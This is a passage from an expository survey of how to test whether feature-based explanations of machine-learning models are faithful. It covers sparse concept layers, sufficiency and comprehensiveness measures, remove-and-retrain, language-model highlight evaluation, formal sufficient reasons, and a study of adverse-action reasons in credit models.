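They cut the final layer of each model to the five largest weights per class and counted how many predictions changed on the bird data. Unlike the 2021 accuracy figures, this directly measures agreement with the full model. Predictions changed for 49.2% of images in LF-CBM, 81.4% in LaBo and 98.3% in LM4CV, all earlier concept models. In their own model, VLG-CBM, trained to use an average of five concepts per class, only 0.12% changed. That low figure was almost guaranteed, since there was little left to cut. The high figures show that short lists fail for named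 features as well as for anonymous deep features.

Srivastava and colleagues propose that researchers compare such models at a fixed number of effective concepts, which is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{w_{cj} \neq 0\}$$

for $C$ classes and $k$ concepts. A model that uses every concept for every class has an NEC of $k$, however small most of the weights are.

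Besides keeping lists short, they want to stop models from passing hidden information through concepts with irrelevant names. They prove that this can happen even in a layer whose "concepts" are random mixtures of $d$ deep features. A linear classifier on $k$ random concepts can approximate any linear classifier $w$ on the original features with an expected squared error of at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\Bigl(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Bigr)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d$$

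where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. Once there are as many random concepts as features, the error is zero, because the final layer can undo the mixing. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

Using few concepts makes it harder to undo the mixing, but how much harder depends on the data. These are the accuracies at five effective concepts, with ordinary image networks underneath:

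| Concept layer | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 41.49 | 68.91 |
| LF-CBM | 60.30 | 53.51 |
| VLG-CBM | 73.15 | 75.79 |

Meaningful concepts have a clear advantage on ImageNet, but on birds, random mixtures beat LF-CBM by 15 points and come within seven points of VLG-CBM. If someone gave those random mixtures plausible names, the classifier would be fairly accurate and would give a complete list of about five reasons per species, but every reason would be nonsense. Limiting a model to five concepts makes the list complete, but showing that the names are right takes separate evidence. VLG-CBM has some, because it trains each concept on images in which an object detector has located the thing named.

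### Sparse autoencoders in language models

Language models make a sparse replacement harder to build, because they have many layers and an answer can depend on all of them. A sparse autoencoder offers something more modest. It rewrites the activity $h$ at one point in the model as a sum of feature directions $d_i$, with strengths $z_i$ that are mostly zero for any given input:

$$h = c + \sum_i z_i d_i + e$$

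Here $c$ is a constant and $e$ is the part of the activity that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Unlike in a decision layer, "sparse" here means that only a few features are active for any one input, though the model's full set may run to many thousands.

The two autoencoder studies from 2026 described earlier used removal tests, which cannot show whether the listed features are sufficient. A keep-only test would keep the $z_i$ of the listed features, set the others to zero or to their averages, and run the rest of the model.

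The result would depend on how the researcher treats $e$. If she leaves it in place, any information it carries will be wrongly attributed to the listed features. If she removes it, the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the list. She can check for both problems by running the model with $e$ and none of the listed features, and then with every autoencoder feature and no $e$. If the model does well in the first run, the listed features don't explain its success on the keep-only test. If it does badly in the second, the autoencoder hasn't captured something the task needs, and no list drawn from it can be sufficient by itself.

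The weight-sparse language models of 2025 have no error term, because their circuits are parts of the model itself. But like the Hannover classifiers, they are new models, so a circuit found in one is only indirect evidence about a dense model that does the same task.

### Additive credit models

In lending, models that are easy to read came first. A scorecard is an additive model, meaning that its score is a sum of separate functions of each feature:

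$$s(x) = a + \sum_j g_j(x_j)$$

In an additive model, a factor's contribution is the subtraction described earlier, and correcting that factor improves the score by exactly that amount. But the model cannot make a short credit history matter only when utilisation is high, unless its designer adds a term for the two factors together.

An additive model makes clear how much each factor counted, but four reasons can still be a poor summary, as the earlier example of the applicant with 100 small shortfalls shows. For four reasons to summarize a decision well, the model must also be sparse. If $m$ factors counted against an applicant and the notice names the $k$ largest, those $k$ must account for at least $k/m$ of the total points lost. Four reasons out of six cover at least two-thirds of the points lost, whereas four out of 100 might cover as little as 4%.

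A model can be sparse without being additive. If it uses only credit history, utilisation, delinquency and inquiries, the lender can list all four. But if history and utilisation interact, the lender still has to decide how to divide their joint effect.

A lender can read its list of reasons off a small additive model only if that model makes the decisions. If the lender decides with a complex model and fits the small one to explain it, the explanation might list delinquency when the complex model had relied mostly on utilisation. The sparse decision layer has the same problem, but it matters more in lending because a creditor's reasons must describe factors that it actually considered or scored.

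## Measuring whether highlighted features explain a single prediction

A lender that uses one model to make decisions and another to explain them has to check, for each applicant, whether the reasons fit the decision model. Accuracy over a test set can't show whether they fit for a particular applicant.

Let $s(x)$ be the score, usually a probability, that the model gives to the class it predicted for the input $x$. A researcher changes the input in a way that depends on the list of highlighted features and records how the score for that same class changes. Measures of this kind don't use the correct label, so a list can explain a wrong prediction well.

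### Three measures

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven collections of texts in which people had marked the words that support the right answer. Comparing a model's highlighted words with the marked ones shows whether the highlights look reasonable to a person. To find out whether the model relied on them, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two further measures. If $R$ is the set of highlighted features, $x^{R}$ the input with only those features, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the input without them, then

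$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply the keep-only and removal tests to a single prediction. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive. With only the five highlighted words it gives 0.90, and without them it gives 0.40. Sufficiency is the drop from 0.95 to 0.90, which is 0.05, and comprehensiveness is the drop from 0.95 to 0.40, which is 0.55. Both results favour the list, since low sufficiency is evidence that the five words are enough for the prediction and high comprehensiveness is evidence that the prediction depends on them.

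Neither number measures whether the answer changed. A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the review classified as positive, while a much smaller fall from 0.52 to 0.48 makes it negative. For a refusal letter, whether the decision reverses may matter more than how far the score falls.

Sufficiency can also be negative. Suppose a mixed review scores 0.60, but its two highlighted words, "wonderful" and "moving", score 0.99 by themselves. Sufficiency is then −0.39. Lower sufficiency counts as better, so these two words rank above a list that reproduces the score exactly, even though they leave out every word that pulled the score down. Shanklin and colleagues describe a related measure that avoids this problem, the prediction gap on unimportant features, in which a researcher alters the unlisted features and records the size of the change in either direction.

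Infidelity, which *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced, applies to explanations that give each feature a number. Write $\phi$ for the row of attributions and $I$ for a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution that the researcher chooses. The attributions predict that the score will fall by $\phi^\top I$, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

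$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

If two features that can be on or off have attributions of 0.3 and 0.1, switching both off should lower the score by 0.4. If the score falls by 0.6 instead, the squared error is 0.04. Infidelity therefore tests whether the attributions predict how the model responds to certain changes, and the result depends heavily on which changes are chosen. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* reports that many existing explanation methods are each optimal for some choice of changes. If the only change is a jump from the applicant's values to the reference profile's, infidelity is zero whenever the attributions add up to the whole difference between the two scores, even if they divide it wrongly among the features.

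### One prediction, three rankings

Shanklin and colleagues prove that the three measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features, each present or absent, and an input in which all four are present. These are the scores that matter:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
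| 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
| 3, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |
| One or none | 0 |

Dividing all the scores by 20 would turn them into probabilities without changing any ranking. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so the result does not depend on unusual model behavior.

Three candidate explanations, A, B and C, each assign a number to each of the four features and list the two features with the highest numbers. To measure infidelity, we remove one feature at a time, with each feature equally likely to be removed. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively, and A assigns exactly these numbers.

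| | Attributions | List | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

For example, B's numbers miss the true falls by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so the average squared error is 102/4, or 25.5. The features on B's list, 2 and 3, score 7 on their own, so sufficiency is 20 − 7 = 13. The remaining features, 1 and 4, score 5, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 5 = 15.

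Each explanation is best on one measure. A is perfect on infidelity but last on the other two. Removing feature 1 or feature 2 alone lowers the model's score more than removing any other single feature, but these two features add almost nothing to the score without features 3 and 4. A would no longer be perfect on infidelity if the changes included removing features 3 and 4 together, because the fall predicted from A's numbers is 3 and the actual fall is 19.

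Sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict because of such interactions. In an additive model, removing a list of features lowers the score by exactly what the list contributes on its own, so the two measures always agree about which of two lists is better. A list can still satisfy one claim and fail the other, as the refusal example near the start showed. Infidelity can disagree with both measures even in an additive model, because it penalises assigning the wrong amounts to features as well as ranking them in the wrong order.

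This small example proves that the measures can conflict. It doesn't show how often they do in real models, though earlier studies that Shanklin and colleagues cite have found such conflicts in practice. It also shows only which explanation is better on each measure, not whether either is good enough. B wins on sufficiency even though its list keeps only 7 points out of 20, which is too few to be sufficient.

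### Averaging over list lengths

A test at one length depends on where the list happens to stop. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also averaged sufficiency and comprehensiveness over lists containing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. For images, a common measure is the area over the perturbation curve. The researcher divides the picture into small squares, replaces them with random pixels in order of supposed importance, and averages the fall in the score over all steps from 0 to $L$:

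$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\mathbb{E}\bigl[s(x) - s(x'_k)\bigr]$$

where $x'_k$ is the picture after $k$ replacements.

Averaging over list lengths avoids an arbitrary cutoff but favors lists that lower the score early. In the four-feature example, removing the first feature on A's list lowers the score by 12, and removing the first two lowers it by 14. The corresponding drops are 2 and 19 for C, and 3 and 15 for B. Averaged over zero, one and two removals, the drop is 8.7 for A, 7 for C and 6 for B. A therefore ranks first on the average, although it ranked last on comprehensiveness at a length of two.

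That preference may suit an engineer who wants to know which features matter most. But when someone receives a letter with four reasons, the test should use lists of four features, because an average that includes lists of one and fifty features is a poor check on those reasons.

### What the disagreement is about

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a single requirement but an incomplete one, because a list of features alone is not a definite claim. To measure the list's faithfulness, someone must first decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, what result would count in the list's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published measures in terms of these choices and show that each rewritten measure ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

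On this view, the question to ask is which claim the explanation makes in the setting where people use it, not which measure is the true one. The credit notices described earlier serve as a test case for this approach.

Poor measurement of a single quantity can't fully explain why the measures disagree. They disagree even in the four-feature example, where there is no sampling or noise and every number is exact, so better procedures couldn't bring the results together. Unreliable measurement may still contribute to the disagreement in other cases. A 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

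The measures may also track different concepts under one name. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychology to measures for image explanations and found that the measures did not capture the same notion of fidelity. Someone might hold that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation uses the features it names, and that no experiment on inputs and outputs can establish this.

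The argument seems weaker against this second view. Shanklin and colleagues find that all eight measures share a standard, the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, but they included only measures that work this way. An engineer who cares about internal computation would reply that the survey left out her standard. Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to measures of the kind they examined.

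The practical advice for a lender or an engineer is to state the claim they are making about an explanation and then test that claim. Some recent work reports more than one measure, which helps because a method that does better on one might do worse on another. *CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025) generates altered cases that flip a prediction and others that don't, then ranks features by how differently their values are distributed in the two groups. On diabetes and heart disease data, it reports better sufficiency and comprehensiveness than established methods.

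They also repeated the procedure 100 times for a single case in each dataset, and the importance values varied more than those of an existing counterfactual method. A method can therefore score well on average over a test set even when the features it lists for a particular patient depend partly on the run.

### Unnatural inputs

All of these measures require running the model on altered inputs, which can be very different from its training data. A classifier trained on whole reviews may be given five disconnected words. A credit model may be given a file with most of its fields blank, or one whose balance, limit and utilisation are inconsistent. If the score collapses, it may be because the missing features mattered or only because the input was unusual.

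In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be. They took a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly and replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with a constant value. Its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, and the original network failed because it had not been trained on such pictures.

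This matters most for comprehensiveness, because a low score after removing the highlighted features may be due to the strangeness of the altered input rather than the model's dependence on those features. Removing almost anything else might have lowered the score too. In the keep-only test, the same strangeness can make an adequate list of features look bad.

Comparing the list with random lists of the same length helps, since removing either produces strange inputs. This takes little compute and works for a single prediction. But it fails when random removal already does severe damage. If random removal brings accuracy down to 0.5%, no list can do noticeably more harm. Another option is to fill the gaps with plausible values instead of blanks. This makes the inputs less strange, but the result then depends on someone's judgment of what is plausible.

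### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels of every picture by supposed importance, replace the top fraction with the average colour in both the training and the test pictures, and train a new network from scratch. If the new network is much less accurate, the ranking had found pixels that carried information. They repeat the training five times for each setting and compare the ranking with a random one and with a simple edge detector, neither of which uses any information about the network.

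On this test, the basic methods evaluated did no better than a random ranking. Only some of the methods that combine many noisy estimates did clearly better, and one well-known method that averages them did worse than a single estimate.

ROAR never tests the original network on the damaged pictures. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network as well. That is reasonable, but if accuracy doesn't drop, the original may still have relied heavily on the removed pixels, while the retrained network learned to use others that carry the same information. *GANMEX* (2020), which used ROAR to compare explanation methods, notes that ROAR indicates the key features of the dataset more than those of a particular model.

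Hooker and colleagues support retraining with an artificial example that illustrates the problem. They generate 16 features, four of which carry a signal, and fit a linear model. They then remove features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that carry no signal. Without retraining, accuracy falls quickly, which they count as an error of the older test. With retraining, accuracy doesn't fall until they start removing the informative features.

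But their formula adds a shared disturbance to all 16 features:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

Here $z$ is the signal, $\eta$ is the disturbance and $\epsilon$ is a little independent noise. For the 12 uninformative features, $a$ is zero but $d$ generally isn't. Those features contain the disturbance, so the best linear model subtracts them to remove it from the other four. They are suppressor variables, like the heartbeat channel described earlier. Accuracy falls when they are removed without retraining because the fitted model depends on them. After retraining, the new model cancels the disturbance using only the four informative features. The older test therefore correctly showed that the original model depends on the 12 features, even though ROAR correctly showed that the data allow a new model to do without them.

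Redundancy limits ROAR as it limits the ordinary removal test, so Hooker and colleagues repeat the test at several levels of removal and look for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy of the redundant information is removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR is persistently biased towards blurry attributions, so a method could score better by smoothing its importance maps.

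ROAR also evaluates a ranking method over a whole dataset. It doesn't show whether the highlighted pixels explain the classification of one photograph, and a lender could not use it to check the reasons given in one letter.

### An example from education

Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, apply the method to models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. They use two datasets from an American tutoring platform, a 2012 set with about 2.6 million answers and a 2009 set with 241,000. The model combines many decision trees and uses 13 named features, such as the problem's difficulty and the student's earlier accuracy at the same skill. A version of SHAP for decision trees ranks the features.

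They removed the top features, retrained the model and compared the result with ten random removals of the same size. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Features removed | 2012: top-ranked | 2012: random | 2009: top-ranked | 2009: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
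| 0 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.780 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.757 | 0.739 | 0.772 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 0.762 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.627 | 0.730 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.688 | 0.594 | 0.710 |

Removing the top features does more harm than removing random ones every time. But when only one feature is removed, the gap is only about twice the standard deviation across the random draws, and Padi and colleagues base their conclusion on the whole series of comparisons.

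Random removal is a weak baseline. Padi and colleagues also tried two simpler rankings, one based on how much each feature improved the trees during training and one on how much the model's performance drops when the feature's values are shuffled. Both did about as well as SHAP. With seven features removed from the 2012 data, the shuffling method lowered the AUC to 0.586, compared with 0.632 for SHAP. The result supports sensible rankings in general but gives little reason to prefer Shapley values.

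Ten of the 78 feature pairs in the 2012 data also have a correlation of at least 0.4, so a retrained model can partly make up for removed features with the ones that remain. Padi and colleagues once took the steady decline in AUC as a sign that this redundancy was not a problem, but have since withdrawn that argument.

They also found by accident that the removal test can help expose a faulty feature. In an early version, a calculation error let each training answer leak into the feature for skill difficulty. That feature received about 36% of all SHAP importance, and the model's AUC on new students fell from about 0.77 to 0.63. The ranking failed the removal test until they corrected the error. This failure does not necessarily mean that SHAP misdescribed the faulty model. SHAP may well have correctly identified a feature that the model relied on but that was useless for new students, and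 retraining without such a feature would do no harm.

Padi and colleagues test global rankings. They also give SHAP explanations for three individual students as illustrations, but say they have not tested whether such explanations are stable or faithful.

### Highlighted words in language models

Researchers can avoid both strange inputs and retraining by constructing cases in which they already know what the model used. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, do this for language models that answer questions using a passage of text. For example, they ask where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, and supply a passage that places them in Ankara. From memory, the model would answer "Newport". If it answers "Ankara" instead, it must have used the passage, and a faithful explanation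 should highlight words there.

They use four arrangements: a passage that contradicts the model's memory, an irrelevant passage with a tempting wrong answer, two contradicting passages with different answers, and one passage of each kind. They also swap the order of paired passages. Across four datasets and five language models, they compare four ways of highlighting words:

- deleting each word and recording the change in the answer's probability;
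- integrated gradients, which adds up the score's sensitivity to each word along a path from a neutral input;
- the model's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on each word as it processes the text;
- MechLight, their own method, which uses the attention components that matter most for taking information from a passage.

To see whether highlights reveal the source of an answer, they compare the average rank of the passage's words when the model answered from memory with their rank when it answered from the passage. If the average is 7 in the first case and 4 in the second, the margin is 3, and a positive margin is good. They also test how well the top highlights allow someone to predict which source the model used. If $Y$ is the source and $X$ the importance scores of the top words, the measure is

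$$\frac{I(Y; X)}{H(Y)}$$

that is, the information the highlights carry about the source, as a share of all there is to know about it. Highlights that settle the matter get 1, and highlights unrelated to it get 0.

MechLight did best in all four arrangements. Integrated gradients and attention weights, both widely used, did poorly in most of them. Every method became less accurate as the passages grew longer. With two passages, deletion and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, next to the question, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one, regardless of which one the model had used. Highlights in the second of two documents may therefore be an effect of the order.

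The evidence about passages is strong, because the answer shows its source. Sun and colleagues also test whether the top-ranked word is the answer, "Ankara", which is a less secure standard. The model presumably also needed the club's name and the word "headquarters" to know that Ankara was relevant, so a method that ranks one of those first isn't obviously wrong. The design also depends on a conflict between the passage and the model's memory. When the two agree, as they usually should, the answer doesn't show which one the model used.

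Highlighting single words can miss interactions between them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" appears in both a claim and the evidence for it. The match between the two supports the verdict, but separate scores for each word don't show this, so some methods score pairs of words or phrases. The same kind of interaction occurs in the credit model in which a short history matters only when utilisation is high.

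### Lists that guarantee the prediction

Sufficiency tests one way of filling in the missing features. A much stricter standard requires the prediction to stay the same however we fill them in. A set of features $S$ is a formal sufficient reason for the prediction $f(x)$ if

$$f(z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } z \text{ with } z_j = x_j \text{ for all } j \in S$$

A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any feature from it would mean the prediction is no longer guaranteed. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, the bankruptcy alone is a minimal sufficient reason for refusal.

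Suppose the four-feature model answers "yes" when the score is at least 10. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so any list of features gives its lowest score when all other features are absent. The three top-two lists then score 1, 7 and 6, so none of them guarantees a "yes". Features 1, 2 and 4 together do, because they score at least 18 whether or not feature 3 is present, and no two of them would be enough. A formal reason therefore includes as many features as the guarantee requires, whereas the length of a top-k list is chosen in advance. A formal reason also doesn't need a ranking, and one prediction may have several equally good reasons.

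That strictness can make a sufficient reason very long. For example, suppose an applicant falls 2.0 points short under a model with 100 features, each of which could raise her score by as much as 0.2 points at its best value. If nine features were free to vary, they could add at most 1.8 points and she would still be refused, but a tenth could get her the loan. Every sufficient reason for her refusal must therefore contain at least 91 features, too many for a letter to state usefully. The list is much shorter for models that use few features, since it can't contain more features than the model uses.

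Checking whether the listed features guarantee a prediction can also take a lot of computation. With 20 unlisted yes-or-no features, there are about a million combinations to try, and with 40 there are about a trillion. Faster methods exist for some kinds of model, but probably not for all. A neural network can represent any logical formula, so checking whether an empty list guarantees its output can mean checking whether a formula always gives the same answer, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. Finding the shortest list that guarantees the prediction is harder still, because it also requires searching through the possible lists.

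Additive models are an exception. For these, one can calculate how far each feature could move the score towards the opposite decision, then let features vary, starting with those with the smallest possible effects and stopping just before they could together reverse the decision. The features still held fixed are a shortest sufficient reason. Models are also easier to check when their score always moves in one direction as a feature increases. The Wells Fargo researchers imposed this on six of their ten features, so to check a refusal one could set any unlisted features among those six to their most favourable values and search only over the other unlisted features.

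Setting every feature to a favourable value may produce an applicant who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Limiting the guarantee to realistic applicants would shorten the list, but the lender would then have to define which applicants are realistic. Anchors, a method that Conti and colleagues mention, searches for rules that keep a prediction the same while the other features vary. It estimates from samples how often a rule holds, so the rules are shorter and take less computation to find, but they are not guaranteed to hold.

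A feature can guarantee a prediction without the prediction depending on it. If an applicant has two bankruptcies on file and either would be enough for a refusal, each is a sufficient reason, but removing only one would not change the decision.

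## Tests of the reasons given for lending models' decisions

A lender can check whether the four features its software names have more to do with a refusal than four others would, although a letter with four reasons cannot give a guarantee that covers every possible applicant. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) ran such checks on commercial software, using real credit files. They did the work at Stanford's business school with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation that first published it in 2022.

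### The models and the tools

The files came from one of the three national credit bureaus and described people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. Blattner and Spiess built four models to predict whether an applicant would seriously default on a card or go bankrupt within two years of opening an account. One used XGBoost, a program that builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

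| Model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

They call the models with 44 features simple and those with 652 complex. The complex models also have a more elaborate structure, so the study can't separate the effect of structure from the effect of the number of features.

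Seven companies joined the project: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Five of them named reasons for refusals, and the study does not reveal whose results are whose. With four open-source versions that the researchers ran themselves, there were nine tools:

- Four ranked features by SHAP value and named those that raised the predicted risk most (signed SHAP).
- Two ranked features by the size of the SHAP value, whether the feature raised or lowered the risk (unsigned SHAP).
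- Three used LIME.

Unsigned SHAP can name a feature that counted in the applicant's favour, which makes no sense as a reason for refusing him.

Each tool named four features for each of the same 3,000 applicants. The researchers treated an applicant as refused if a model predicted a chance of default above 10%. They drew the 3,000 from applicants the XGBoost model refused, so the other models may have approved some of them.

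### Did the named features matter?

In the nearest-neighbour test, the researchers found another real applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named features, and checked whether the model refused that person too. In the perturbation test, they changed the four features, in the applicant's favour where possible, and recorded what happened to his predicted chance of default. They also ran both tests on four random features. These are the averages:

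| Model and choice of features | Neighbours the model approved | Change in chance of default (points) | Applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex: signed SHAP | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| Complex: LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| Complex: random | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic: signed SHAP | 9% | −7 | 9% |
| Logistic: LIME | 18% | −12 | 16% |
| Logistic: random | 27% | +1 | 2% |

On the complex models, signed SHAP did better than a random choice of features: the model refused 96% of the neighbours who matched on the four features SHAP selected, compared with 67% of those who matched on random ones. LIME did barely better than chance. With unsigned SHAP, the model refused only 76% to 85% of the neighbours, so ignoring the direction of a feature's effect made the results much worse. The open-source tools did about as well as the commercial ones, and the ranking rule mattered more than differences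 between the companies' software.

Results for the logistic regression were more mixed, with signed SHAP doing better on the nearest-neighbour test and LIME on the perturbation test. Blattner and Spiess suggest that LIME did well here because it approximates a model with a linear one, which suits a logistic regression. Individual tools also varied widely around the averages. The logistic regression approved 27% of applicants after the features named by one signed SHAP tool were changed, but only 2% after the features named by another were changed.

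FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a shorter account for policymakers, concludes that no tool performed best across all the regulatory tasks in the project. But signed SHAP performed best in both tests of refusal reasons from complex models.

Four of the companies also submitted their own credit models, which used between 20 and 1,306 features. In five of these models, changing the named features led to approval for 11% to 38% of applicants. In three of the five, however, the first two features on a list had a larger effect than the other two only about half the time. A customer who assumed that such a letter listed reasons in order of importance would often be wrong.

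### What the two tests can show

The two tests correspond roughly to the claims of sufficiency and dependence. A complex model usually refuses people who share the four features listed by signed SHAP, so those features are close to sufficient for refusal. But the model still refuses 87% of applicants after those features change, so the refusal seldom depends on them.

The nearest-neighbour result is weaker evidence of sufficiency than it looks, because people who match on four features tend to be alike in other ways too. Suppose a model scores utilisation and ignores the card balance, but the two nearly always move together. A tool that named the balance could pass the test, because people with the same balance would mostly have the same utilisation. A letter giving the balance as a reason would still break the rule that reasons must describe factors the creditor actually considered or scored.

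The perturbation test would expose that mistake, because changing a feature that the model ignores doesn't change the prediction. But the test changes features without changing others that normally change with them. For example, a file may list separate counts of mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. If the test improves only one count, the prediction may barely change even if late payment was the main problem. A small fall in the predicted chance of default is therefore poor evidence that a reason was unimportant. The sample also included people far above the 10% cutoff, for whom four changes were very unlikely to be enough to bring them below it.

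Random features are an easy benchmark in a model with 652 features, most of which presumably have little effect. As a harder test, Blattner and Spiess also compared changing each named feature with changing the feature most closely correlated with it. On the complex models, the features named by signed SHAP always had the larger average effect, whereas those named by LIME did in only 56% of comparisons. This is good evidence that signed SHAP can distinguish a feature the model relies on from a closely correlated one. But these effects are averages over 3,000 people, and a tool that does well on average can still name the wrong features in many individuals' letters.

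The tests also don't show that the named features were the most important ones. Blattner and Spiess say that without a known right answer, they can compare tools with each other and with benchmarks but can't judge them in absolute terms. A list might beat both random and correlated features and still leave out the feature that did the most harm.

The study also did not test the letters that applicants receive. The bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some features from the companies, so nobody could translate the features into the phrases used in those letters. With hundreds of features, that translation could lose or distort a lot.

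### How often the tools agreed

Two tools that explain the same refusal by the same model may name different features. The table gives the average number they had in common, out of four:

| Pairs of tools | Logistic regression | Complex models |
|---|---|---|
| Both signed SHAP | 2.38 | 1.79 |
| Both LIME | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| All pairs | 1.76 | 0.74 |

Two random lists of four from 652 features would share about 0.02 features on average, so an overlap of 1.79 is far above chance. Even so, on average, two tools of the better type disagreed about more than half of the list.

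Blattner and Spiess's figures only partly support their claim that most of this disagreement comes from fine distinctions between related features and disappears once one allows for feature families and correlations. When they sorted the features into 14 categories, such as "credit utilization" and "age of account", agreement between signed SHAP tools on complex models rose from 1.79 to 2.25, which removed about a fifth of the disagreement. With 56 narrower categories, agreement was 2.13.

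Agreement reached 3.10 only with four categories based on the type of loan, such as "mortgage" and "credit card". With so few categories, lists will often match by chance, and an applicant would learn almost nothing from a letter that gave "credit card" as a reason.

The correlations show a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, features in the same position on two signed SHAP lists had an average correlation of 45 in the complex models, compared with 17 for random pairs. LIME's average was 13, no better than random. SHAP's average is only moderate, and it presumably includes positions where both tools named the same feature, which would raise it.

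### Paths to approval

In the study's second task, which US law does not require of lenders, five companies tried to find changes that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. The researchers told them which features could change in that time and how much those features typically changed in real files.

| Model | Average changes per applicant | Approved after the changes | Changes outside the observed range |
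|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

One tool got 98% of applicants approved by the XGBoost model, but it changed an average of 235 features for each. The least successful tool made four changes and got 7% approved. Nobody could act on a letter with 235 suggestions. Making the changes would be somewhat easier than taking 235 separate steps, because one act, such as paying off a card, can alter dozens of features at once. But the applicant might pay off the card with a personal loan, which would make other features worse.

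The features in these paths often differed from the ones the same company had given as reasons. For 25% to 37% of applicants, depending on the model, the two lists shared no features. The paths that two companies proposed for the same person usually shared none either. So even a tool that is good at finding what raised an applicant's score may be a poor source of advice.

### When a feature matters to the score but not to the decision

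SHAP and LIME normally explain a model's score, whereas a refused applicant wants an explanation of the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show that a feature can have the largest effect on the score and no effect on the decision. Suppose that $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each 1 if a risk factor is present and 0 if it is absent, and that a system refuses anyone whose score is at least 1:

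$$s = A + B + 10AC + 10BC$$

An applicant with all three factors scores 22. The Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over the six possible orders, are 6 for $A$, 6 for $B$ and 10 for $C$, so $C$ ranks first.

Yet $C$ can't change the outcome for anyone. If $A$ or $B$ is present, the score is at least 1 even without $C$. If both are absent, the score is 0 with or without $C$. Removing $C$ lowers this applicant's score from 22 to 2, which is still a refusal. He would be accepted only if $A$ and $B$ were both absent.

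A user of Shapley values can answer this objection by applying them to the decision instead of the score. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, the values become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the irrelevant factor gets no weight.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues answer that the applicant still can't learn from these values what would change the decision. A second system, with the score $AB$, also gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but in that system removing either factor is enough for approval. The same ambiguity arose earlier with joint penalties.

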